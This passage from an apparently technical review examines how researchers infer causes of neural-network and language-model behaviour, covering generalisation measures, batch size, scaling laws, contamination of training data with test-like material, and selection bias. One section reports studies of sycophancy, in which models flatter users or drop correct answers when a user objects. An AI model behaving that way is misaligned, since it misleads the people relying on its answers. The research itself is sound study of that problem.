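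Before applying it, they removed pairs whose gaps were too close to tell apart with 10,000 test images. Otherwise a measure could fail because it mispredicted a difference that was only noise. Width affected the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained.

All 24 measures failed, since each was wrong for every pair of seeds in at least one comparison. A few measures based on the size of the weights rose with more training data even though the gap shrank. This happened mostly in shallow, narrow networks. One flatness measure did well at predicting the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 but failed from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures with depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On the other dataset, photographs of house numbers, some measures predicted every change in depth correctly.

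The disagreement resembles the one between Dupré and Cartwright over average effects. A measure that fails the worst-case criterion does not predict the direction of every change in the gap, but it may still have some influence on the gap. For example, depth might reduce the gap through one mechanism while increasing sharpness, which raises the gap by a smaller amount. Sharpness would then predict the wrong direction even though it was a real cause.

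The criterion also depends on how finely researchers divide the grid. When Dziugaite and colleagues pooled all comparisons that made the same change, such as depth 2 to depth 3, the highest sign-error for some measures was well below 100%. They don't claim that their method identifies causes. A complete causal explanation should hold under every change of settings, but a measure that holds under the changes in one grid may still fail elsewhere.

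### Fractal dimension

Another proposed explanation of generalisation concerns the path that a network's weights follow during training. Several groups of theorists modelled this path as a fractal, a shape with detail at every scale. They proved upper limits on the generalisation gap that rise with the path's fractal dimension, a measure of how densely the path fills the space around it. In experiments, networks whose paths had higher dimensions tended to have larger gaps.

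Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, repeated those experiments with six learning rates and six batch sizes. They trained each network until it converged and then for 5,000 more steps to sample the path. They calculated the dimension first from ordinary distances between weights and then from differences in the network's losses. For a seven-layer network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the loss-based dimension had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the gap. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, a training setting rather than a property of the trained network, had a correlation of −0.98. The settings could therefore explain most of the relationship between the dimension and the gap.

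Tan and colleagues tested whether the dimension and the gap were still linked once the training settings were known. For each batch size, they calculated the conditional mutual information between the two, given the learning rate. They compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the values among networks with the same settings. If the real score was not unusually high, they treated the dimension and the gap as independent given the settings. This was the result in 20 of 24 tests on MNIST, which covered two networks, two dimensions and six batch sizes. In most tests on a dataset of California house prices, the link remained.

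Each MNIST test used only 60 networks, ten for each learning rate, so it could have missed a weak link. The results still show that much of the original correlation could have come from the settings.

The link on house prices may not support the theory either, because the test ignores the direction of the relationship. Tan and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, which measure how the dimension and the gap move together after a regression removes the influence of the learning rate. For the loss-based dimension, these were negative at every batch size of 99 or more and reached −0.82. The theory predicts a positive relationship, and the overall correlation across the grid was positive. The regression may not remove all of the learning rate's influence, so the negative values may be partly an artefact, but they hardly confirm the theory.

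A more direct test changed a different training condition. Tan and colleagues first trained networks on randomly labelled data until the networks had memorised it, and then trained them on the correct labels. Networks with this start generalise worse, so their fractal dimension should be higher. It was higher for AlexNet, an older and larger image classifier, but lower for a five-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Tan and colleagues could not identify why the prediction held only for AlexNet. The experiment contradicts the practical claim that a higher dimension reliably indicates a larger generalisation gap. The theorems may still be correct, since they contain another term that is hard to measure and may outweigh the dimension.

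Margins, the distances between examples and the boundary at which a network's decision changes, have a similarly mixed record of predicting performance on new data. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) found that large margins often did not correlate strongly with this performance. A margin measure that accounts for the structure of the data predicted it better.

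### The batch-size dispute

Batch size is the number of training examples the algorithm uses for each adjustment of the weights. Researchers set it themselves, so they can test its effect directly. Large batches speed up training because many processors can share the work. In 2017 Keskar and colleagues argued that large batches also lead training to sharp minima that generalise worse. However, other groups increased the batch size with no loss of quality.

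Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, traced much of the disagreement to two choices in experimental design. One was tuning, the search for good values of settings other than batch size. Keskar and colleagues compared two batch sizes at the same learning rate. Several later studies tuned the learning rate for the smallest batch and used a simple rule to set it for larger ones. Both methods favour batch sizes close to the one that best suits the learning rate.

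The other choice was the training budget. Some studies let every network process the same number of examples. With 1.28 million examples, a batch size of 64 allows 20,000 weight updates and a batch size of 6,400 allows only 200, so a network trained with large batches may do worse because its training stopped too early. Keskar and colleagues avoided this by training until the error stopped improving, but their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales signals using statistics from each batch. Changing the batch size therefore also changed these statistics, and other researchers found that changing the statistics alone could reduce quality.

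Shallue and colleagues trained 168,160 models on 35 workloads, each a combination of a network, a dataset and a training algorithm. The datasets included images and text and ranged from 45,000 to about 26 billion examples. They tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each batch size, training an average of about 370 models for each combination of workload and batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches reduced performance on new data.

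They also measured how many adjustments a model needed to reach a target error. At first, doubling the batch size halved that number. The benefit then shrank and eventually disappeared, at a batch size that varied widely between workloads. Large batches therefore look harmful under a fixed budget of examples, because once doubling the batch no longer halves the number of adjustments needed, the budget runs out before the model reaches the same error.

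The sweep contradicts the claim that large batches necessarily harm generalisation, but not the narrower claim that increasing the batch size can do so when the learning rate is left unchanged. Jiang and colleagues' grid used the same learning rates for every batch size from 32 to 128, and smaller batches did tend to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Their grid changed the batch size alone, whereas the sweep also changed the other settings to whatever worked best at each size. The comparison with retuned settings is probably the relevant one for someone deciding whether to use large batches, because they will usually be free to tune those settings too. Differences in tuning effort can also distort comparisons between developers.

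The finding that larger batches do no harm has limits. Shallue and colleagues note that larger batches may need additional measures against overfitting. They also could not measure the best possible performance of any network, only the best they found within their budget. Even on MNIST, performance could keep improving for millions of adjustments with small batches, or for thousands of passes through the data with large ones. A single configuration could take more than 25 hours.

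### Variation between seeds

In a large grid, differences between random seeds largely average out. Each learning rate in Jiang and colleagues' grid, for example, occurs in 729 networks. Seed differences matter more when a study has only one run for each condition, as is common with language models.

PolyPythias (2025), by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, provides runs for measuring this variation. It covers five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, of Pythia, a family of openly published language models. Each size has ten models trained with different seeds, the original and nine new ones. The models mostly developed in similar ways whatever their seed, but a few runs were clear outliers.

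If one run in 20 goes wrong for reasons unrelated to the condition, a comparison of one treated run with one untreated run has about a 10% chance of including one. The researcher could easily mistake the resulting difference for a treatment effect. Training with several seeds for each condition would usually reveal that the run was an outlier. However, all the PolyPythias models are small, and a behaviour that general tests don't measure could vary more between seeds than overall performance does.

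### When the behaviour hardly varies

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) asked whether language models pass through the same phases during training. They compared more than 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion weights. The comparison covered two training datasets and three architectures: the transformer, on which most chatbots are based, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV.

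The models went through similar phases. Early in training, a model's predictions depend mainly on how common each word is. Later they depend on how often a word follows the preceding word, and then on how often it follows longer sequences. Word frequency, the frequency of short word sequences and similarity in meaning between a word and its context explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions for individual words.

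This uniformity counts against explanations that rely on something the models did not share. For example, transformers use attention to combine information from different positions in a text. If the phases required this kind of attention, RWKV and Mamba models would not go through them. The uniformity also counts against claims that the phases require one particular dataset of the two, or a model above some size within the range.

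This evidence does not show which of the shared features produces the phases. All the models learned to predict the next word through small adjustments to their weights, and both datasets consisted mainly of English text. None of these features varied, so any of them could be necessary. The uniformity also does not show that architecture and data have no effect on other behaviour. Two models can go through the same phases of word prediction and still differ in how often they flatter users or invent citations, especially after later training with reward signals.

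There are also far fewer independent observations than checkpoints, because all the checkpoints from one run share the same recipe. The strength of evidence for a claim about architecture depends on the number of separate runs and the number of architectures they covered, which was three here.

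## Evidence from surveys of released models

Developers have published hundreds of models, including large ones, so a survey of them avoids the training costs that limit most sweeps to small models. The researcher makes a table with one row per model, listing its behaviour and its recipe, such as its size and the sources of its training text. A regression, which is a formula or algorithm fitted to the table, then predicts the behaviour from the recipe.

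### What a coefficient means

In an invented survey, the regression for a reading test might be

score = 40 + 12 log₁₀ N + 8 log₁₀ D − 0.2 C

N is the number of parameters in billions, D is the amount of training text in trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), and C is the percentage of that text that is code. The coefficient −0.2 means that, among surveyed models with equal N and D, those with 30% code tend to score 4 points lower than those with 10%.

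A developer who raises the share of code from 10% to 30% may see a different result. Developers who use a lot of code are often building programming tools, and they may make other choices that lower reading scores but that the table doesn't record. The shares of code, web pages, books and other sources also add up to 100%, so more code means less of something else. If the formula includes every source except web pages, its code coefficient compares code with web pages. Leaving out books instead would give a different coefficient from the same data.

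Adding more columns soon becomes impossible because the mixture of training text alone can have thousands of components, as König and colleagues point out, and few models are fully documented. Researchers therefore group the sources into a handful of categories and assume a simple shape for the relationship.

### Estimating recipes from what models write

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) built such a table for 92 open base models, which are trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. All are standard dense transformers with between 11 million and 110 billion parameters, and most date from 2019 to 2024. Seventeen belong to the Pythia family, and five are small models that Liu and colleagues trained themselves on different amounts of code.

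The architecture columns include the number of layers, the method of encoding word order and the batch size. For data, Liu and colleagues recorded the shares of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text. Many developers had not published these shares, so the researchers also estimated them from the models' output. A base model imitates its training text, so the text it generates without a prompt should contain roughly the same mixture. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts from each model, using only the marker that opens a document as input, and had GPT-4o mini sort the texts into the same categories. They added these estimates to the table as extra columns alongside the documented shares.

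To check the sorting, one of the researchers labelled 300 documents by hand. Human and machine labels agreed on 86% of the 258 documents left after the researchers excluded incoherent and unclassifiable texts. Liu and colleagues then compared the output of models trained on three open collections of text with the contents of those collections. The correlation was 0.92 for web pages and 0.68 for code, but only 0.37 for books. Because this check covered only three collections, even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they look.

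### How much the recipe adds to scale

Liu and colleagues compared two predictors built from decision trees, which can capture curved relationships and combinations of features. One used only the number of parameters and training tokens, while the other could also use the remaining columns. They fitted each predictor to two thirds of the models and tested it on the rest, rotating until every model had been tested. The table gives the average error, in percentage points of accuracy, for five of the tests. The first column of errors comes from guessing the median score for every model.

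| Test | Median guess | Scale only | All columns | Reduction from scale only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU (general knowledge, with five examples) | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 17% |

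The extra predictors reduced the average prediction error by 3% to 28% across the tests, which is less than 3 points in absolute terms. Model size and the amount of training text account for most of what the predictors can explain about scores in general knowledge and mathematics, but for less on Lambada and HumanEval, where the kind of text seems to matter more.

Liu and colleagues compared the two predictors by repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds, which gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻²² for Lambada. Every repeat used the same 92 models, so the p-value shows only that the larger predictor's advantage does not depend on random choices in the analysis, not how well it would hold up in a different set of models. Liu and colleagues also selected the extra columns by how much each one reduced the prediction error, which may exaggerate the larger predictor's advantage.

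### Code, web text and the confirming runs

Decision trees have no coefficients, so Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to see which columns mattered. A column's Shapley value for one model is the average change in the prediction when that column's value is added to the predictor's inputs, taken over every order in which the columns could be added. Like a coefficient, it describes the predictor and does not directly show what would happen in training.

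Models trained on a higher share of code had better predicted scores on HumanEval and worse ones on several language tests, including Lambada. Both differences appeared above roughly 20 to 25% code. Liu and colleagues concluded that 15 to 25% code balances programming and language performance. That range depends on how much a developer values one relative to the other, which no survey can determine.

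They also found that more web text goes with lower scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead models to repeat popular falsehoods. This finding uses the share of web-like text in a model's own output rather than the documented share of web pages in its training data. A model could write web-like text for other reasons, for example because its developer used little synthetic question-and-answer material. TruthfulQA scores also vary little between models, since guessing the median for every model gives only a small error, so web text has little variation to explain.

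Unlike most surveys, this one included an experiment. Liu and colleagues trained models of 460 million parameters on different mixtures from Dolma, an open collection of text, and kept the other settings the same. They stopped each run after 10 billion tokens, although they had planned its learning rate for 100 billion. Because small models answer few of these questions correctly, the researchers measured the loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct answer a higher probability.

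| Share of code | Loss on HumanEval | Loss on Lambada | Loss on Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.533 | 3.406 | 3.944 |
| 20% | 1.350 | 3.419 | 3.989 |
| 25% | 1.331 | 3.426 | 3.966 |

Raising the share of code from 10% to 25% reduced the programming loss by 13% and raised the Lambada loss by 0.6%. Both changes are in the direction expected from the survey, but the Lambada change is very small, and the loss on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, was highest at 20% code. The published settings list a single random seed, so the small differences in the language tests could be no more than variation between identical runs. The benefit of code for programming is much clearer.

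The runs on web text are less convincing. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 28.9% with 30% web text to 28.0% with 90%, a difference of about seven questions. The loss did not rise steadily either, and was lowest at 50% web text. Liu and colleagues describe the runs as largely confirming the survey and call the evidence preliminary, but even that seems generous for truthfulness.

Developers are more likely to publish a model that performs well, which can exaggerate the benefit of its new features. Liu and colleagues applied a correction from medical and economic meta-analysis, based on whether noisier estimates show larger effects. After the correction, models with rotary position embeddings, a way of encoding word order, still scored 1.5 points higher than others of similar size and training length (95% interval 0.9 to 2.2). The correction cannot account for unreleased models, and it does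 not adjust for other differences between older and newer models.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims would need experiments. Their table has few models above 50 billion parameters and lacks most details of optimiser settings. Decision trees also cannot extrapolate beyond the sizes in the table, so the survey cannot predict how a larger model would respond to more code.

### Predicting behaviour from shared capabilities

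Researchers can also use a survey to predict one behaviour from others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) started from the fact that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. An ordinary scaling law relates error to training compute within one model family, which often has only three to five models. Ruan and colleagues wanted a law that would hold across families.

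They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models. The first combination, close to an average of all the scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third programming. Together the three captured about 97%. Their law has three parts:

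B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ log C + ν

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ β · S + α

B is a model's benchmark results, S its three capability scores, C its training compute, and E its error rate on a harder task. The function σ⁻¹ turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. The weights γ, β and α are the same for all models, while θ and ν differ between model families. Within a family, the first capability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

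Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and tested it on 30 trained with more. For arithmetic, they set the limit at a quarter of that compute. The law predicted the stronger models' results on tasks such as unscrambling words, where ability had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. With many intermediate models included, the apparent jump became a steep but smooth curve. They also used weaker models' results to predict GPT-4's scores on tests of autonomous agents. In May 2024 they published their formulas ahead of new releases, and by September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were accurate for those models too.

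Later work kept the idea of shared capabilities but questioned whether a single scaling law fits all models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes laws based on shared capabilities as more accurate than those based on compute or parameter count. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) lets model families differ in how their abilities grow with scale, and finds skill-specific patterns that vary across benchmarks and families. Liu and colleagues found two main dimensions in their survey, general language ability and coding.

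None of this success requires the law to describe causes. Substituting the second equation into the third gives

σ⁻¹(E) ≈ (β · θ) log C + (β · ν + α).

The law uses θ and ν to account for all differences between families' recipes, including data and architecture, but it does not estimate the effect of any one difference. S is a summary of behaviour that a developer cannot set directly.

Programming scores received a large weight in predicting how well a model performs as an agent, and Ruan and colleagues describe programming ability as driving that performance. The weight would be just as large if a third factor, such as careful selection of training data, improved both. A developer who raised the programming score by training on questions like those in the benchmark might gain nothing on agent tasks, and the prediction would then fail even though it had worked for every earlier model. Ruan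 and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores leaked benchmark questions. Testing the law on new releases shows that the correlations persist while developers keep working in much the same way, but not what happens when one of them changes a single training condition.

One of their analyses does have a causal part. They tested each model on school mathematics with and without chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. Since each model served as its own comparison, the difference in its scores is the effect of the prompt. The benefit grew with capability, and they could predict its size in the stronger models from the weaker ones. But the treatment was an instruction given after training, which is far easier to switch on and off than a training condition.

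### Does preference training cause sycophancy?

Researchers often attribute sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, to preference training. In this stage, developers train a model on judgements about which of two answers is better, and human judges often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them. A regression across released chatbots is a poor test of this explanation because nearly all of them have had preference training. However, some developers publish a checkpoint after every stage of training. The checkpoints from before and after preference training share the same architecture and pretraining data, so these can't explain a difference in sycophancy between them.

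Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did this for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Each had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example conversations, before preference training. Two of them then had a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Averaging the published scores over the three models gives these percentages of sycophantic answers:

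| Test | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Validates the user when giving personal advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, lowered it in four and left one unchanged. The average increase was 4.2 points in the four that rose and 0.3 points across all nine. The largest increase after fine-tuning was in OLMo 3's stage with checkable rewards, where agreement with the user's opinion rose by 11.7 points, compared with 2.2 points in preference training.

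Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, partly because every fine-tuned checkpoint already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as it did after preference training. That percentage overstates the case a little because the opinion test offers two options, so a model that chose at random would agree with the user half the time. Tülu 3's agreement rate rose from 84.8% after fine-tuning to 92.0% after preference training, so fine-tuning accounts for about 83% of the agreement above chance.

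The sample is also small. Treating the three models as a random sample of recipes gives a 95% interval of about −7 to +7 points for the average change. The results contradict a claim that preference training typically adds 10 points, but they are compatible with an increase of 5. They cover only methods that train directly on pairs of answers, and might differ for a chatbot trained on ratings from millions of users. Sycophancy could also have entered through the example conversations used for fine-tuning, if those came from chatbots that had already had preference training.

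Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, cover far more models, with 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. A lineage is one path from a base model to a release. In their test, the model judges a short moral account, such as one about someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint starts from the same answer. The user then states the opposite opinion or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Their measure of capitulation is

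share of verdicts reversed after the opposite opinion − share reversed after the neutral remark.

The subtraction matters because models early in training often reverse a verdict for no reason. At the end of OLMo 3's first pretraining stage, the 7-billion-parameter model reversed 46% of its verdicts after a neutral remark. The first test in Yang and colleagues' study counts every switch from a right answer to a wrong one after an objection, so this instability may partly explain the base models' high scores.

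In most lineages, models already capitulated before any fine-tuning or preference training. The capitulation rate typically changed by about 11 percentage points between the base model and the release, rising in some lineages and falling in others. This contradicts the claim that preference training creates the behaviour, at least for this kind of test.

In OLMo 3, capitulation rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps, when the developers introduced data containing instructions and answers. That stage usually also introduces a new, higher-quality mixture of text, which could have contributed to the rise. Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters, had instruction-style text in its pretraining data but showed little capitulation until fine-tuning, so instruction data alone is not enough to produce the jump.

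*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that partly conflicts with Huang and Cai's, based on 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every later checkpoint. The results may conflict because Huang and Cai supply the first answer, and a base model may abandon an answer more easily if it did not produce it. Whether later training creates capitulation or only adjusts it therefore depends on what counts as capitulation.

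Average rates of sycophancy also don't show which questions a model changes its answer to under pressure. Huang and Cai tried to predict this pattern for released models from their earlier checkpoints, after allowing for verdicts that change without pressure. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, the checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a different model trained from the same base removed only 19%. Part of that advantage arises because the preference checkpoint is nearly the finished model. But across the models they compared, the shared base predicted at most 15% of the pattern when the user stated an opposing opinion, so most of it must have formed in later training. Two models can therefore have the same rate of sycophancy but fail on different questions, and a survey that records only the rate can't distinguish them.

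## How data, compute and design choices distort comparisons of released models

Developers usually change several things at once between models. A model from 2024 typically had different training text, more compute, a newer architecture and better-tuned settings than a model from 2022, so a survey that compares the two on one of these features also compares them on the others. König and colleagues single out calendar time as a confounder for this reason. Some of these distortions are large enough to explain most or all of the difference a survey finds.

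### Training data that resembles the test

At equal compute, newer base models score higher than older ones on standard benchmarks, which suggests that developers have found better architectures or training methods. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested another explanation, that newer models have had more practice at the kind of question the benchmarks ask. They call this training on the test task, and they do not consider it cheating because the model does not need to see the test questions themselves. For example, some developers add instructions with sample answers to the pretraining text, and others rewrite part of that text as questions and answers. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mixtures of training text by checking how trial models scored on benchmarks.

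The survey covered 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted this formula to each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. The constant c marks the level of compute below which models do no better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

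The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, which would be expected if the newer models had already trained on similar material.

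They also reproduced the lead experimentally. They trained copies of the larger pre-2023-cutoff models for one pass on the practice material and compared them with older models without this training. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. Further practice training for both groups cut the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

Another check changed the format of the questions. MMLU lists four options and asks the model to pick one. In a cloze format, the researcher leaves out the options and calculates which answer is the most probable continuation according to the model. ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use the cloze format, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried both formats. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between newer and older models at equal compute.

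| Test | Options listed | Options listed, after equal practice | Cloze format |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | about 7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| ARC | 12.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Only the differences in the first column were statistically significant. The newer models' advantage seems to have come from handling the multiple-choice format better rather than from greater knowledge.

König and colleagues object that scores after fine-tuning measure how well a model adapts to a task rather than what it learned in pretraining, which was the original question. Two models can reach the same score after training on 600,000 mathematics problems even if one was much better at mathematics beforehand. The objection is weaker for general knowledge, because the cloze results required no fine-tuning and also showed no lead for newer models. Fine-tuning also did not simply equalise the models,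 since compute predicted MMLU scores even more closely afterwards. The mathematics test was not reformatted in a comparable way, so training on that many problems may have taught the older models mathematics as well as the style of the test.

The adjustment also changed comparisons between families. Before it, Qwen 1.5 was well ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same curve. In a survey of the original scores, any feature that Qwen 1.5 had and Pythia lacked would therefore have looked beneficial. The apparent compute threshold at which older models began to beat guessing on MMLU also fell, from around 10²² training operations to about 6 × 10²⁰ after 64,000 practice examples.

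### Compute and calendar time

In surveys of released models, growth in compute can also be mistaken for progress in methods. Researchers measure such progress as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that matches an older one with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from hundreds of language models, that better algorithms produced a gain of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for that figure by training small models with and without the main innovations.

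Most of the innovations each brought a gain of less than 2 times. Together, including the move from LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) to transformers, they brought a gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding published estimates for better data, better division of text into tokens and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each token, raised the total to about 76 times. The survey's estimate is 290 times that total.

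Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to an advantage that grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the transformer's gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.35, where C is compute, that growth alone raises the gain by a factor of 4.1^0.35 ≈ 1.64 each year. Even if nothing new were invented, this increase would appear as steady algorithmic progress in a regression that includes the release date.

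The apparent rate of progress depends on which architecture the models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers would improve by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would show a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Early transformers contribute a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training text contributes 3.7, and the remaining innovations contribute 2.6. This leaves a factor of 6.5 in the survey estimate unexplained. The extrapolation runs from models with at most 29 million parameters to budgets above 10²² operations, so a small error in the slope would change the total considerably. A better-tuned LSTM would also reduce the gain. The survey estimate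 may be too high as well, since Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that the correlation between compute and measured efficiency inflated it about tenfold. The small-scale result is more secure. Someone training a small model has probably gained less than a factor of 100 from these innovations.

### Tuning

An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights at each step of training. AdamW has long been the standard one for language models, but the inventors of several alternatives have claimed that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten alternatives after tuning every optimiser, including AdamW, with the same care.

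Many earlier comparisons ran AdamW with a learning rate taken from the 2020 recipe for GPT-3. On a model with about 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that changing this one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as those claimed for most alternative optimisers. Using identical settings for every optimiser is also unfair, because the best settings differ between them. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1.

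Wen and colleagues tuned one setting at a time, keeping a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. To compare another optimiser's speed with AdamW's, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of training text. They used the curve to estimate how much text AdamW would need to match the other optimiser's loss, then divided this by the amount the other optimiser had used.

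No alternative optimizer trained models more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. This speedup shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, a model trained with Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 66.98% on ten benchmarks, compared with 67.15% for AdamW.

The ranking of the alternatives is less certain. Semenov and colleagues, working at the same time, found that the optimiser Mars did better than Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues suspect that the other group's much smaller batches explain most of the disagreement.

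The researchers could correct the problem in these controlled experiments by tuning again, but they can't do this with released models. A developer who adopts a new optimiser has probably spent extra time tuning it. A survey doesn't record tuning effort, so the optimiser's coefficient would include the benefit of the tuning.

### Selection into release

A survey of released models contains only those that developers decided to publish. Developers test their models before release and may withhold some, and this selection can create an association between a training condition and a behaviour even when the condition has no effect on the behaviour.

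Suppose developers train 100 models with extra code and 100 without. The extra code improves programming but has no effect on flattery, so 40 models in each group flatter heavily. The developers publish all 100 models trained with extra code because they program well. From the other group, they publish the 60 models that don't flatter heavily but only 10 of the 40 that do. Among published models, 40% of those with extra code flatter heavily (40 of 100), compared with 14% of those without it (10 of 70). The release decisions alone produced this 26-point difference. Epidemiologists call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from programming skill and flattery collide at the decision to publish.

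Release decisions can also hide much of an effect. Suppose that training on approval ratings raises the number of models that flatter heavily from 10 in 100 to 40 in 100, and that developers withhold nine out of ten heavy flatterers in both groups. Of the models released, 4 of the 64 trained on ratings flatter heavily (6%), compared with 1 of the 91 trained without them (1%). A survey of released models would therefore show a difference of about 5 percentage points, although the training caused an increase of 30.

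In this second example, withholding models does not change the odds ratio, which is (40/60) / (10/90) = 6 before and (4/60) / (1/90) = 6 afterwards. A researcher who knew that release depended only on flattery could therefore recover the relative strength of the effect. But in the first example, where release also depended on programming skill, the odds ratio is misleading too. If developers withheld every heavy flatterer, the survey would contain nothing to compare.

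Correcting properly for selection requires information about the models that developers withheld, which they seldom publish. A survey's inclusion criteria also introduce selection. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could include only models whose developers had disclosed the amount of training text, and those developers may differ in other ways from developers who don't disclose it.

### Shared ancestry

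Many released models are related, even across families. Different developers often use the same public text collections or start from the same base model. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public leaderboard with 4,576 models, of which 796 were versions of Qwen2.5. Models can also be related through distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. Two chatbots distilled from the same teacher can share its habits even if they have different developers and architectures.

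Related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. If each family has *m* models, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of models and ρ (rho) is the within-family correlation, the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between families. For 90 models in 15 families of six, with a correlation of 0.8, this gives

90 / (1 + 5 × 0.8) = 18.

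The denominator accounts for each model varying together with its five relatives, which makes the variance of the overall average five times what it would be for 90 unrelated models. If the standard deviation between models is 10 points, the standard error of the average is 10/√18 ≈ 2.4 points rather than 10/√90 ≈ 1.1.

Adding more models from the same families hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of models from each, 15 families would provide no more information than about 19 unrelated models (15/0.8). Thirty families of three models each would provide as much as about 35 unrelated models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accounted for this problem by using clustered standard errors, which treat each family as a separate group.

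The calculation applies to conditions that vary only between families. When a condition varies within families, comparing two models from the same family gives a more precise estimate, because subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels out whatever the two share. The variance of the difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ) for two models from the same family and 2σ² for two unrelated models, where σ is the standard deviation between models and ρ is the correlation between models in the same family. If ρ is 0.8, comparing models from the same family reduces this variance to a fifth.

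### Comparing like with like

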